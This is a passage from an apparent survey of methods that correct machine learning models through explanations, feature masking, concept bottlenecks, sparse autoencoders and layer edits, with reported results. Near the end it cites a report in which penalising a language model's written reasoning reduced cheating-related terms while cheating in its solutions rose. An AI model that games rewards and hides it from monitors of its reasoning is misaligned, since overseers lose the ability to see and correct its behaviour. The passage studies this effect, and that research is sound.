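The ratings helped in all three rows. The model improved on sentences that don't follow but got somewhat worse on sentences that do, so in the first row its overall accuracy rose only from about 50% (the same as guessing) to 57%. The expert's ratings made little difference when the five new pairs were random, because many of the training pairs were then hard to compare with them. So the method worked best when the researchers already knew about the fault and chose cases that showed it.

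Some of the gain is possible without human feedback. *FastIF* (2020), which introduced the fast approximation, reports that further training on influential examples alone improved a model's accuracy on HANS by 2.5%. A similar procedure hardly changed the results in the HILDIF experiments.

People can also correct the labels of influential training examples. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* describes CINCER, a method used when the label a person gave a new example conflicts with the model's prediction. CINCER shows the training examples that contribute most to the conflict, and the person can relabel the new example, the old ones or both. Relabeling improves the data for later training, whereas HILDIF mainly changes how much each example counts.

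### Advice about what should count

Corrections in CAIPI and the gradient penalty train the model to ignore something. In the paper recommender with thumbs beside its terms, users can also give positive advice, such as "more papers about this". *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the paper on the recommender, presents the recommender's method as a general way to give advice to opaque models. The method requires only a model's inputs and outputs and the ability to train the model on new examples.

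LIMEADE reverses LIME's procedure. It starts with a person's opinion of one feature and produces examples that teach the model that opinion. Suppose a classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, and the person says that the skis count *against* skateboarding. LIMEADE searches a pool of unlabelled pictures for regions that look like the skis, labels the pictures containing them "not skateboarding", and adds those pictures to the training data. If the person had said that the feature counts towards skateboarding, LIMEADE would label the pictures "skateboarding".

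These artificial training examples, called pseudo-examples, are guesses, because a picture with skis in it could also contain a skateboard. LIMEADE therefore gives more weight to pseudo-examples that resemble the original case. For example, if a reader of papers on language processing asks for more about "BERT", the advice should not apply to biology papers, where BERT can be the name of a gene.

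In the recommender, each click on a term produces a single pseudo-example. LIMEADE finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent and averages the lists of numbers that represent them. It labels this average as liked or disliked and adds it to the user's ratings.

Lee and colleagues first tested LIMEADE on 20 image classifiers, such as one that detects giraffes. Each classifier started with one positive and one negative picture, and their average accuracy was 66.8%. The researchers then either added another labelled picture of each kind or used LIMEADE to apply advice about two such pictures. The advice came from existing outlines of the objects and from LIME's scores, so no person took part. Ordinary labelling raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and LIMEADE by 9.3. LIMEADE did better for 16 of the 20 objects, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven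 of them. For motorcycles, LIMEADE raised accuracy by 16.0 points and ordinary labelling by 9.4, but for scissors, ordinary labelling was significantly better.

When the classifiers started with ten examples, LIMEADE did not significantly improve them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may already have learned where the objects were, or that they benefited from the background, which the advice did not cover. The way LIMEADE weights its pseudo-examples could also be the reason.

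They then asked 21 people to set up a feed of research papers with the recommender, once with explanations and thumbs for terms and once with ratings of whole papers only. All 21 felt more in control with the thumbs, and 17 trusted that version more. When they rated recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the version without thumbs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four people complained that clicking a term had too strong an effect, which the researchers later reduced. So people's sense of control was poor evidence that their feedback had improved the recommendations.

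The result was better in records from 30 feeds that people had set up on the public website. The researchers trained the recommender on some of each user's paper ratings, with and without the advice about terms, then measured how well it ranked other papers, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Rated papers used in training | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.908 |
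| With advice | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.913 |

The improvement was significant only when the researchers combined the results for all three numbers of rated papers. It was largest for users who had rated few papers. Two ratings with advice worked about as well as five without it, but these users had given advice on an average of 4.4 terms, so they may not have saved any clicks.

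## Can people switch off what a model has learned?

When a person crosses out a word in an explanation, they correct one prediction, and many such corrections may not add up to a better model. People can also judge the patterns that a model has learned to detect. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called learned features, which its last layer weighs to choose an answer. If a feature responds to something irrelevant, people can switch it off for every input at once. By contrast, the attribution penalties described in the previous section can only discourage a model from using a cue.

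### Word clouds and a mask

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch off features in networks that classify texts. Each network had 30 features, which responded to runs of two, three or four words. FIND shows each feature as a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activated it, with stronger activations in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". For each cloud, ten Mechanical Turk workers chose the class it belonged to or said it could be either. In the main experiments, FIND switched a feature off unless the majority chose the class that the network used it to support.

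The network normally calculates the probabilities of the classes as

p = softmax(W f + b)

where f lists the values of the 30 features for a text, W contains each feature's weight for each class, and b is a constant for each class. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. FIND adds a mask, Q:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Q is a table the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies each weight in W by the matching entry in Q. All entries in Q start at 1, and setting a feature's column to 0 switches that feature off.

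One feature in a classifier of restaurant reviews had weights of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative", although some workers thought its word cloud was positive. If the feature has a value of 5 in a review, it adds about 1.05 to the positive score and 1.93 to the negative one. If the other evidence is balanced, the probability of "negative" is 71% with the feature on and 50% with it off.

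FIND then retrains only the last layer on the original data. The mask stays in place, so the network can't start using the feature again, though it can give more weight to other features.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews so that some features would be poor. Switching off the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten lowest raised it slightly, to 0.743. When the task was to sort product reviews into four categories, switching off even the ten lowest-rated features lowered the score, from 0.829 to 0.821. The ratings were a poor guide for another type of network, which processes a text word by word. The researchers suspect that its word clouds did not describe the features accurately.

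They also tested networks on texts from a different source than the training data.

| Training data | Test data | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity | More of the same posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity | Web pages on the same subjects | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Reviews of clothes | More reviews of clothes | 0.862 | 0.856 |
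| Reviews of clothes | Reviews of music | 0.695 | 0.701 |

For the newsgroup posts, the votes switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Many of the prominent words for the atheism class were again the names of people who posted. For the clothes reviews, the votes switched off only six. One of these responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews but don't express an opinion. Most of the other features were already relevant, so there was little to gain. In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledge that FIND works better on serious bugs than on subtle ones.

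### When one feature does two jobs

The same researchers tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers, one that distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies and one that detected abusive messages. To measure bias, they calculated how far the false positive rate for texts mentioning men was from the overall rate, did the same for texts mentioning women, and added the two differences. They calculated a second score the same way from false negatives. A score of 0 means that the classifier makes that type of error equally often for both groups.

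| Classifier and measure | Original | After the workers' votes | After a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: bias in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse: bias in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Surgeon or nurse: F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not: bias in false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive or not: bias in false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
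| Abusive or not: F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

For abusive messages, the workers' votes made the bias worse, even though they had been instructed not to treat gender as evidence. Many features responded to phrases that combined gender with something relevant, such as "she supervises nursing students" or "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably judged these features relevant, so the features stayed on.

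One annotator then applied the stricter rule of switching off any feature whose main phrases included a gendered word. This reduced the bias in both classifiers, but in the one for abusive messages it removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered F1 by four points. Whoever judges a mixed feature has to either keep the shortcut or give up useful evidence. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore recommend combining FIND with methods that separate the patterns. They also point out that larger models take more work to review, since even the basic version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer.

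### Deciding in advance what each feature means

Developers can try to prevent mixed features by naming the features before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. For a knee X-ray, one part predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The other part receives only these ten values and predicts the severity of the arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. In symbols,

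ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the X-ray, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted severity. The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as the severity.

A radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that value, and f recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true values from the data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily, from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Even without corrections, the best bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network, with an error of 0.418 compared with 0.441.

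They also tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Corrections helped here too, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of concepts. The researchers consider these results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same concept labels.

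Overwriting a concept corrects one answer but leaves the model unchanged. If the next X-ray has the same flaw, the model may wrongly report a bone spur again. To repair the model, a developer would have to train it further on the corrections.

A correction can also fail because the value in the bottleneck doesn't quite mean what its name suggests. When Koh and colleagues trained one model's two parts together with too little emphasis on predicting the concepts, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its answers slightly worse. Concept values can also "leak", carrying extra information about the input that f learns to use. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty to limit this information, and in its simulated corrections, accuracy rises with each additional group of concepts corrected. The need for named concepts remains a practical limit. Lee and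 colleagues point out that a list of concepts compiled by experts for one task is hard to reuse for another, and sometimes even for another dataset.

Bottlenecks can make a model less likely to learn some shortcuts, even before anyone corrects it. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so that concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

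### Splitting a model's activity into finer features

If nobody has named the features in advance, researchers can search for them in the finished model. Single neurons are often a poor place to look because they respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier rewrite the model's activity as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

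Here x is the list of numbers at one point in the model. Each vᵢ is a direction, a fixed pattern across those numbers, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is present. b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If x̂ is the reconstruction without this error, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The distance between x and x̂ measures how inaccurate the reconstruction is. The sum, weighted by λ, penalizes active features, so most of them stay at zero.

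Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to repair a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as x has numbers, so different patterns were less likely to share a feature. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels didn't indicate whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

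The researchers' method, SHIFT, first looks for the features that matter to the classifier. It defines a feature's effect as the change in the classifier's loss m when the feature's activation a is set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so SHIFT estimates the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (0 − a)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation (a gradient of −0.3). Switching the feature off would then raise the loss by about 0.6. For a better estimate, the researchers combined gradients from ten points between the current activation and zero.

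This left 67 features to review. For each, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. One feature responded to female words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant and set them to zero.

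They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this test, a classifier that ignores gender should match people's gender only about 50% of the time.

| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
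| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier limited to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The keyword method is a kind of concept bottleneck. Its classifier's only input is how closely a biography resembles words such as "hospital" and "tenure". The two methods with gender labels had an advantage over SHIFT because they used the balanced data to choose whatever contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT still matched or beat them on every measure. The retraining used the original one-sided data, but with the gender features switched off, the classifier mostly learned to make better use of profession.

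The researchers also wanted to try SHIFT with neurons, but could understand almost none of them. In a separate test, raters gave the most influential features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and the most influential neurons 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might have found both harder to understand.

SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut beforehand, but Marks and colleagues knew it because they had chosen the training data. A reviewer without that knowledge might have kept more of the gender features. The autoencoders also didn't capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and if a shortcut were in that remainder, reviewers would have no feature to switch off.

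### How stable are these features?

The autoencoder partly determines whether a shortcut has features of its own. Researchers have turned the profession and gender experiment into a standard test, in which a high score means that removing the shortcut's features does little damage to the rest. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its method of training autoencoders consistently scores higher than the standard method on another small model, Pythia 160M.

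Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired the most similar features from two autoencoders for an image model and compared the effects of removing each one. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. A person who removes a feature from one autoencoder therefore can't assume that removing its closest match in another will have the same effect.

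The autoencoder's training data matter too. Lee and colleagues describe a feature linked to a chat model's refusals, which researchers found using chat conversations but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. They warn that gender and profession could cause the same problem. If the two always go together in the training data, a feature that seems to link them may do something else in texts where they don't, and removing it may not correct the bias. They also note that one feature can affect several behaviours and several features can affect the same behaviour, so it may be unclear which feature is responsible.

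A person can review 67 features, but *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) starts with 4,096 candidate directions in the last four layers of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For each direction, a language model, GPT-5-mini, reads a short list of concepts and rates from 1 to 5 how strongly they relate to backgrounds or locations. The method then switches off every direction rated 3 or higher.

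### Removing a known cue from every input

If people already know what the shortcut is, they can look for its direction without reviewing any other features. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, collect some pictures with the unwanted cue and some without, and train a linear classifier to separate the network's activity on the two sets. The classifier's weights give a direction, v, for the cue. Their method P-ClArC then inserts a step into the network that removes differences along this direction:

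h(x) = x − v vᵀ(x − z)

x is the network's activity for a picture, z is the average activity for pictures without the cue, and v has length 1. The product vᵀ(x − z) measures how far x is from z in the direction of the cue, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. This requires no retraining of the network. A second method, A-ClArC, adds the cue to pictures of other classes and continues training, much like the altered copies in the previous section.

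P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network needs lies at right angles to v. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a horse classifier that relies on hurdles. The direction for hurdles may overlap with the one for stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. Suppose two numbers describe a picture and the second measures stripes, the hurdle direction is v = (0.8, 0.6), and z is (0, 0). A zebra with no hurdle nearby has the activity (0, 5). Its position along v is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so P-ClArC subtracts 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8), leaving (−2.4, 3.2). The stripe measurement has fallen by more than a third, even though the picture contained no hurdle.

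Bareeva and colleagues measured this damage on computer-generated pictures of two bird species, using a network they had trained to answer with the second species whenever a green box appeared. P-ClArC raised the network's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered its accuracy on pictures without the box from 98.8% to 40.1%. The F1 score on pictures without the box was 28.6%, which a classifier with that accuracy would get by always giving the same answer. The perfect score on pictures with the box is therefore no evidence of a successful repair, because those pictures all showed the first species.

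The problem also occurred with real photographs. When the researchers removed the directions for plasters, pen marks and light reflections from a skin cancer classifier, its accuracy on photographs without these cues fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. Pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, also activated the direction for reflections.

Bareeva and colleagues therefore let the network make its prediction as usual first. The program removes a direction and recalculates the prediction only if a detector finds the cue or the predicted class is one that the cue tends to accompany. With a detector, accuracy was 97.6% on bird images without the box and 97.0% on those with it. On skin photographs without the cues, it was 83.0%, almost back to the original level.

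Conditional removal leaves pictures without the cue unchanged, but it still damages useful features in pictures that contain it. For the skin photographs, it reduced the share of the network's attribution on the cues only from 9.1% to 8.6%, and removing the directions from every picture reduced it only to 8.2%. If the detector misses a cue, the network keeps using the shortcut.

### Redirecting the cue

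Instead of removing a direction, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, edit one layer so that a picture with the cue produces the same activity there as a cleaned version of the picture. A layer with weights W turns its input k into an output Wk. If k* is the input that comes from the picture with the cue, the edited weights are

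W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The method chooses Λ to bring W′k* as close as possible to the layer's output for the cleaned picture. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. C summarises the inputs the layer normally receives, and C⁻¹ adjusts the edit so this number is small for inputs that have little in common with k*.

The best layer to edit varies with the fault, so the method uses attribution to estimate how much each layer contributes to the difference between the predictions for the two pictures. It then edits the layer where a change should help most. It repeats this until the predictions are close enough or the network's overall accuracy has dropped by a set amount.

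Yang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a pattern to some training pictures of one class. A good repair makes accuracy on that class equally high with and without the pattern.

| Method, with number of cleaned pictures | All test pictures | Affected class, no pattern | Affected class, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.0% | 94.4% | 100% |
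| Ordinary further training (20) | 93.5% | 89.0% | 99.6% |
| P-ClArC (20) | 88.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| A-ClArC (20) | 92.4% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Editing only the last layer (1) | 93.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Editing the chosen layers (1) | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Editing the chosen layers (20) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

P-ClArC made the two accuracies almost equal, but only because the network failed on most pictures of the class. P-ClArC did much less damage when the fault was a planted trigger that made the network give a particular wrong answer. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 6.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.0%. Editing the chosen layers with 20 cleaned pictures reduced the success rate to 0.3% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

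The researchers also edited a skin cancer classifier that relied on the coloured patches described in the previous section. Its accuracy on photographs with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, close to its 61.0% on photographs without them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 79.0% to 80.0%. The edit removed the advantage the patches had given the classifier but didn't make it better at classifying the skin itself.

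This repair required ten cleaned photographs, in which the researchers had covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. A person supplies the cleaned photographs, and the program uses the attribution only to choose which layer to edit. The method therefore suits cues that someone can recognise and cut out, such as a sticker. Cleaned photographs would be harder to produce for cues that affect the whole image, such as lighting or skin tone.

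## Does correcting the explanation correct the decision?

The drop in accuracy on photographs with patches showed that Yang and colleagues' edit had changed the skin cancer classifier's decisions. Often, though, the main evidence for a repair is a more plausible heatmap that no longer highlights the cue. If the explanations are faithful to the model both before and after the correction, this change means that the model now decides differently. But training that rewards plausible explanations can also succeed by making them less faithful, in which case the model keeps using the shortcut and the explanation no longer shows it.

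### A plant disease model that relied on the gel

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, report a repair that did change a model's decisions. They trained neural networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, using pictures of small discs cut from the leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient gel. One network received ordinary colour pictures, and another received hyperspectral pictures, which record many narrow bands of wavelengths, including some that people can't see. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, was 89% with colour pictures and 99% with hyperspectral ones.

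The 99% accuracy looked suspicious, since only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. The researchers made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the activity in one of a network's last layers by its effect on the predicted class. For infected leaves, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps mainly highlighted the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently from the gel under healthy ones.

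A plant biologist decided that the gel was never a valid reason, so the researchers marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant in every picture. They then retrained the network, applying the gradient penalty described earlier to the layer that Grad-CAM uses rather than to the pixels. The new heatmaps highlighted the leaf, and often the spots. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%.

These heatmaps were weak evidence of a repair, because the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty by looking at them. The lower accuracy was also ambiguous, because a network would score lower whether it had given up a useful cue or simply become worse. The researchers had no pictures in which the gel was uninformative, so they replaced the gel in the test pictures with a uniform value. When they used the average of the background, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used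 the average of whole pictures, the original scored 50%, the same as guessing, and the corrected one 82%. The correction had made the network less dependent on the gel, although the benefit varied greatly with the replacement value.

The same correction didn't fully work on the network for colour pictures. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network reliably ignore the background. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour pictures don't contain. A penalty only discourages the model from using one cue, so the data must contain another cue it can use.

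Schramowski and colleagues also studied how explanations affect trust by showing 106 people a simulated model whose accuracy at sorting simple patterns rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose with accuracy among people who saw no explanations and among those whose explanations settled on the correct rule. It didn't rise significantly among those whose explanations settled on a wrong rule. People can therefore withhold trust from an accurate model because of its stated reasons, so a correction that improves only those reasons could lead people to trust a model that still makes decisions the same way.

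### Different explanations of the same repair

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods on images of digits and clothing with a patch in the corner, and on photographs of skin. Four were penalties, based on input gradients, Grad-CAM, influence functions or contextual decomposition. The fifth rewarded attribution on the relevant region, and the sixth added altered copies of training images, as in CAIPI. The researchers measured accuracy and a "wrong reason" score, which is how strongly an explanation highlights the shortcut area. The table shows results for two of the penalties.

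| Pictures and correction | Test accuracy | Wrong reason: input gradients | Wrong reason: Grad-CAM | Wrong reason: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Digits, gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Digits, Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Skin, none | 88.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Skin, gradient penalty | 88.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
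| Skin, Grad-CAM penalty | 88.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |

On the digits, each penalty almost eliminated the patch from the kind of explanation it was applied to, but left more of it in the others. A developer who checked the first network with input gradients would see a perfect repair, while LIME would still show a good deal of the patch. Accuracy helps settle whether the repair worked, since the corrected network scored 98.8% on test pictures in which the patch was uninformative, the same as a network that had never seen a patch.

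On the skin photographs, none of the six methods raised accuracy, though most of the wrong reason scores fell. Friedrich and colleagues count the lower scores as an improvement in the explanations. But neither the accuracy results nor the scores alone can show whether the network had stopped using the coloured patches.

Rewarding a network for using the right region was less dependable than penalising it for using the wrong one. On the patched clothing, a network rewarded for using the shirt can still use the patch as well. Accuracy was 58.2% with the reward, 58.3% with no correction and 89.4% with the gradient penalty.

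The researchers also tested whether the methods could repair a network that had already learned the shortcut, which is the usual situation in debugging. They trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data and then switched the correction on. Four of the methods restored accuracy, but the penalties based on contextual decomposition and influence functions did not.

### Measuring decisions and explanations separately

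Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether better explanations accompany better decisions. They pasted clothing images from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, varying the garment's size, angle and position. The network had to name the type of garment, and the garment's outline served as the rationale.

They then added one of three shortcut cues: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background photograph that went with the garment, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The cue matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. One test set kept the same rate, while in the other the cue was random and matched only 10% of the time.

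The researchers used a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They added four training objectives, one at a time, to the ordinary prediction loss. The first two in the table change the training data, and the other two constrain attributions. The results are for the ResNet18, and the transformer showed the same general pattern.

| Objective | What it adds to training | Accuracy with random cues | Attribution on the garment |
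|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Copies with only the garment, on a neutral background | Clearest gains, for squares and strong background cues | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Copies with the garment covered, for which all ten classes should be equally likely | Rarely improved | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the garment | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
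| Alignment | A penalty on differences between the attribution map and the garment's outline | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

The average gains mentioned earlier, up to 4.8 percentage points from changing the data and at most 1.6 from constraining attributions, were in accuracy with random cues. They were mostly limited to strong shortcuts, and the gain wasn't noteworthy when the training pictures contained no shortcut. The benefits of the four objectives didn't add up when all were used together. The researchers tried five strengths of each objective and reported the one that did best with random cues. A developer without such a test set couldn't choose this way and would probably see smaller gains.

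**Reliance.** To find out what evidence the networks used, the researchers tested them on pictures that contained only the garment and on pictures that contained only the cue. The difference between the two accuracies is the foreground preference:

Φ = A(garment only) − A(cue only)

A network that scores 70% on garments and 40% on cues has a preference Φ of +30 points. Φ also rises when a network gets worse at both but loses more on the cues, so the two accuracies need to be read with it. Sufficiency produced the most dependable shift towards the garment. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the cues, but often reduced it on the garments too.

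Plausibility was measured mainly as the share of the attribution that fell inside the garment's outline. Constraining attributions raised this share by up to 14 points on average. Of the six explanation methods tested, the three based on gradients, which the training had also used, showed the clearest gains. The gains were weaker for LIME and two other methods that hide parts of the picture.

**Faithfulness.** The researchers replaced parts of each picture with a neutral value, once starting with the parts that the explanation ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Their score is

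DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i steps of removing the highest-ranked parts, and 0 if it doesn't. Lᵢ is the same for the lowest-ranked parts. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02, so early changes count most. If removing the top-ranked parts changes the prediction at once, and removing the bottom-ranked parts changes it only at the last step, the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55, close to the maximum of 1.56.

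Faithfulness did not reliably rise with either of the other improvements. In one case, the researchers used all four objectives on a ResNet18 whose training pictures had a matching square 95% of the time. Accuracy with random cues rose, the network relied more on the garment and less on the square, and the attributions moved to the garment, but the faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations shifted towards the garment more than the decisions did, and so understated the network's remaining sensitivity to the square.

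However, a lower score doesn't always mean that training distorted the explanations. Sufficiency doesn't train on explanations, yet when background cues were strong, the score fell for all six explanation methods even as the network became more robust and relied more on the garment. A high score doesn't prove that the network's reasons are good either, since a faithful heatmap may highlight the square.

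Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the results through Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it directly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a similar result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that accidentally penalised a language model's written reasoning, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%.

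The experiment used artificial shortcuts and small images, and all the attribution constraints used simple gradients during training. Other training signals might connect explanations and decisions more closely.

### Why a colour cast survives masking

Sufficiency worked much less well on the colour cast than on the square. Cutting the garment out of the image removes a square in the corner or a background photograph, but a colour cast covers the garment too. If 95% of the shirts have a red cast, 95% of the cut-out shirts are still red, and a network trained on them can still use the colour.

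Penalising attribution outside the garment leaves the same gap. The network can detect the cast from the garment's own pixels, so all of its attribution could lie inside the outline while its answer depended on the colour. The heatmap would then be plausible and could even be faithful, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels matters.

The difficulty is that people giving feedback can mark a region for the model to ignore, such as a corner, but can't mark colour this way. On the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues' penalty on single pixels only partly solved this. A developer who already knows that colour is the problem could instead vary the colour in copies of the training pictures.

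### When the gradient is a poor guide

Gradients can also fail as a training signal when the shortcut is confined to one place. Suppose a patch has a shade of 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other, and a network's output depends only on the shade u:

f(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(u − 0.5)))

The output is almost exactly 0 for the first class and 1 for the second, so the network relies on the patch completely. The gradient is 12.5 halfway between the two shades but only about 0.000015 at the shades themselves, so a penalty on the gradient at the training examples would be practically zero.

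The method of Ghitu and colleagues addresses this problem by penalising the largest gradient it can find near each example. If it searches up to 0.3 away from each shade, it reaches the steep part of the curve. It is also connected more directly to the decision, because a small gradient throughout a region limits how much the output can change, which a small gradient at a single point does not. If the gradient for the marked parts stays below δ everywhere within a distance ε of the example, changing those parts by up to ε can change the output by at most δ × ε.

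The researchers judged the repairs by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group of cases it handles worst. For the skin photographs, the groups were cancers, harmless cases with a coloured patch and harmless cases without one. Every positive film review in the training data began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contained one of the two names at random.

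| Worst-group accuracy | No penalty | Gradient at the example | Largest gradient, random tries | Largest gradient, step-by-step search | Calculated upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a patch | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin photographs | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant pictures | 52.5% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Film reviews with a name | 0.1% | 64.7% | 74.0% | 83.0% | not tested |

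All three versions of the method improved on the ordinary gradient penalty. Only the upper limit covers every change within the range; the other two can miss the worst case. For the plant pictures, the standard deviation between runs was 29 points with random tries but only 1 point with the upper limit. On the digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each picture, a common way to get steadier heatmaps, was no better than the ordinary penalty.

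The ordinary penalty's result on the skin photographs shows another way attributions can mislead. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to both the marked and unmarked parts, so it had learned little from either. Low attribution on a shortcut therefore does not by itself show that the model has switched to better evidence.

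The method still depends on the quality of the markings. When the researchers deliberately corrupted them, enlarged markings did the most damage, because they also covered relevant parts of the picture. Markings that were too small made little difference. People who are unsure where a shortcut ends are therefore better off marking too little than too much, at least with this method.

### Testing a claimed repair

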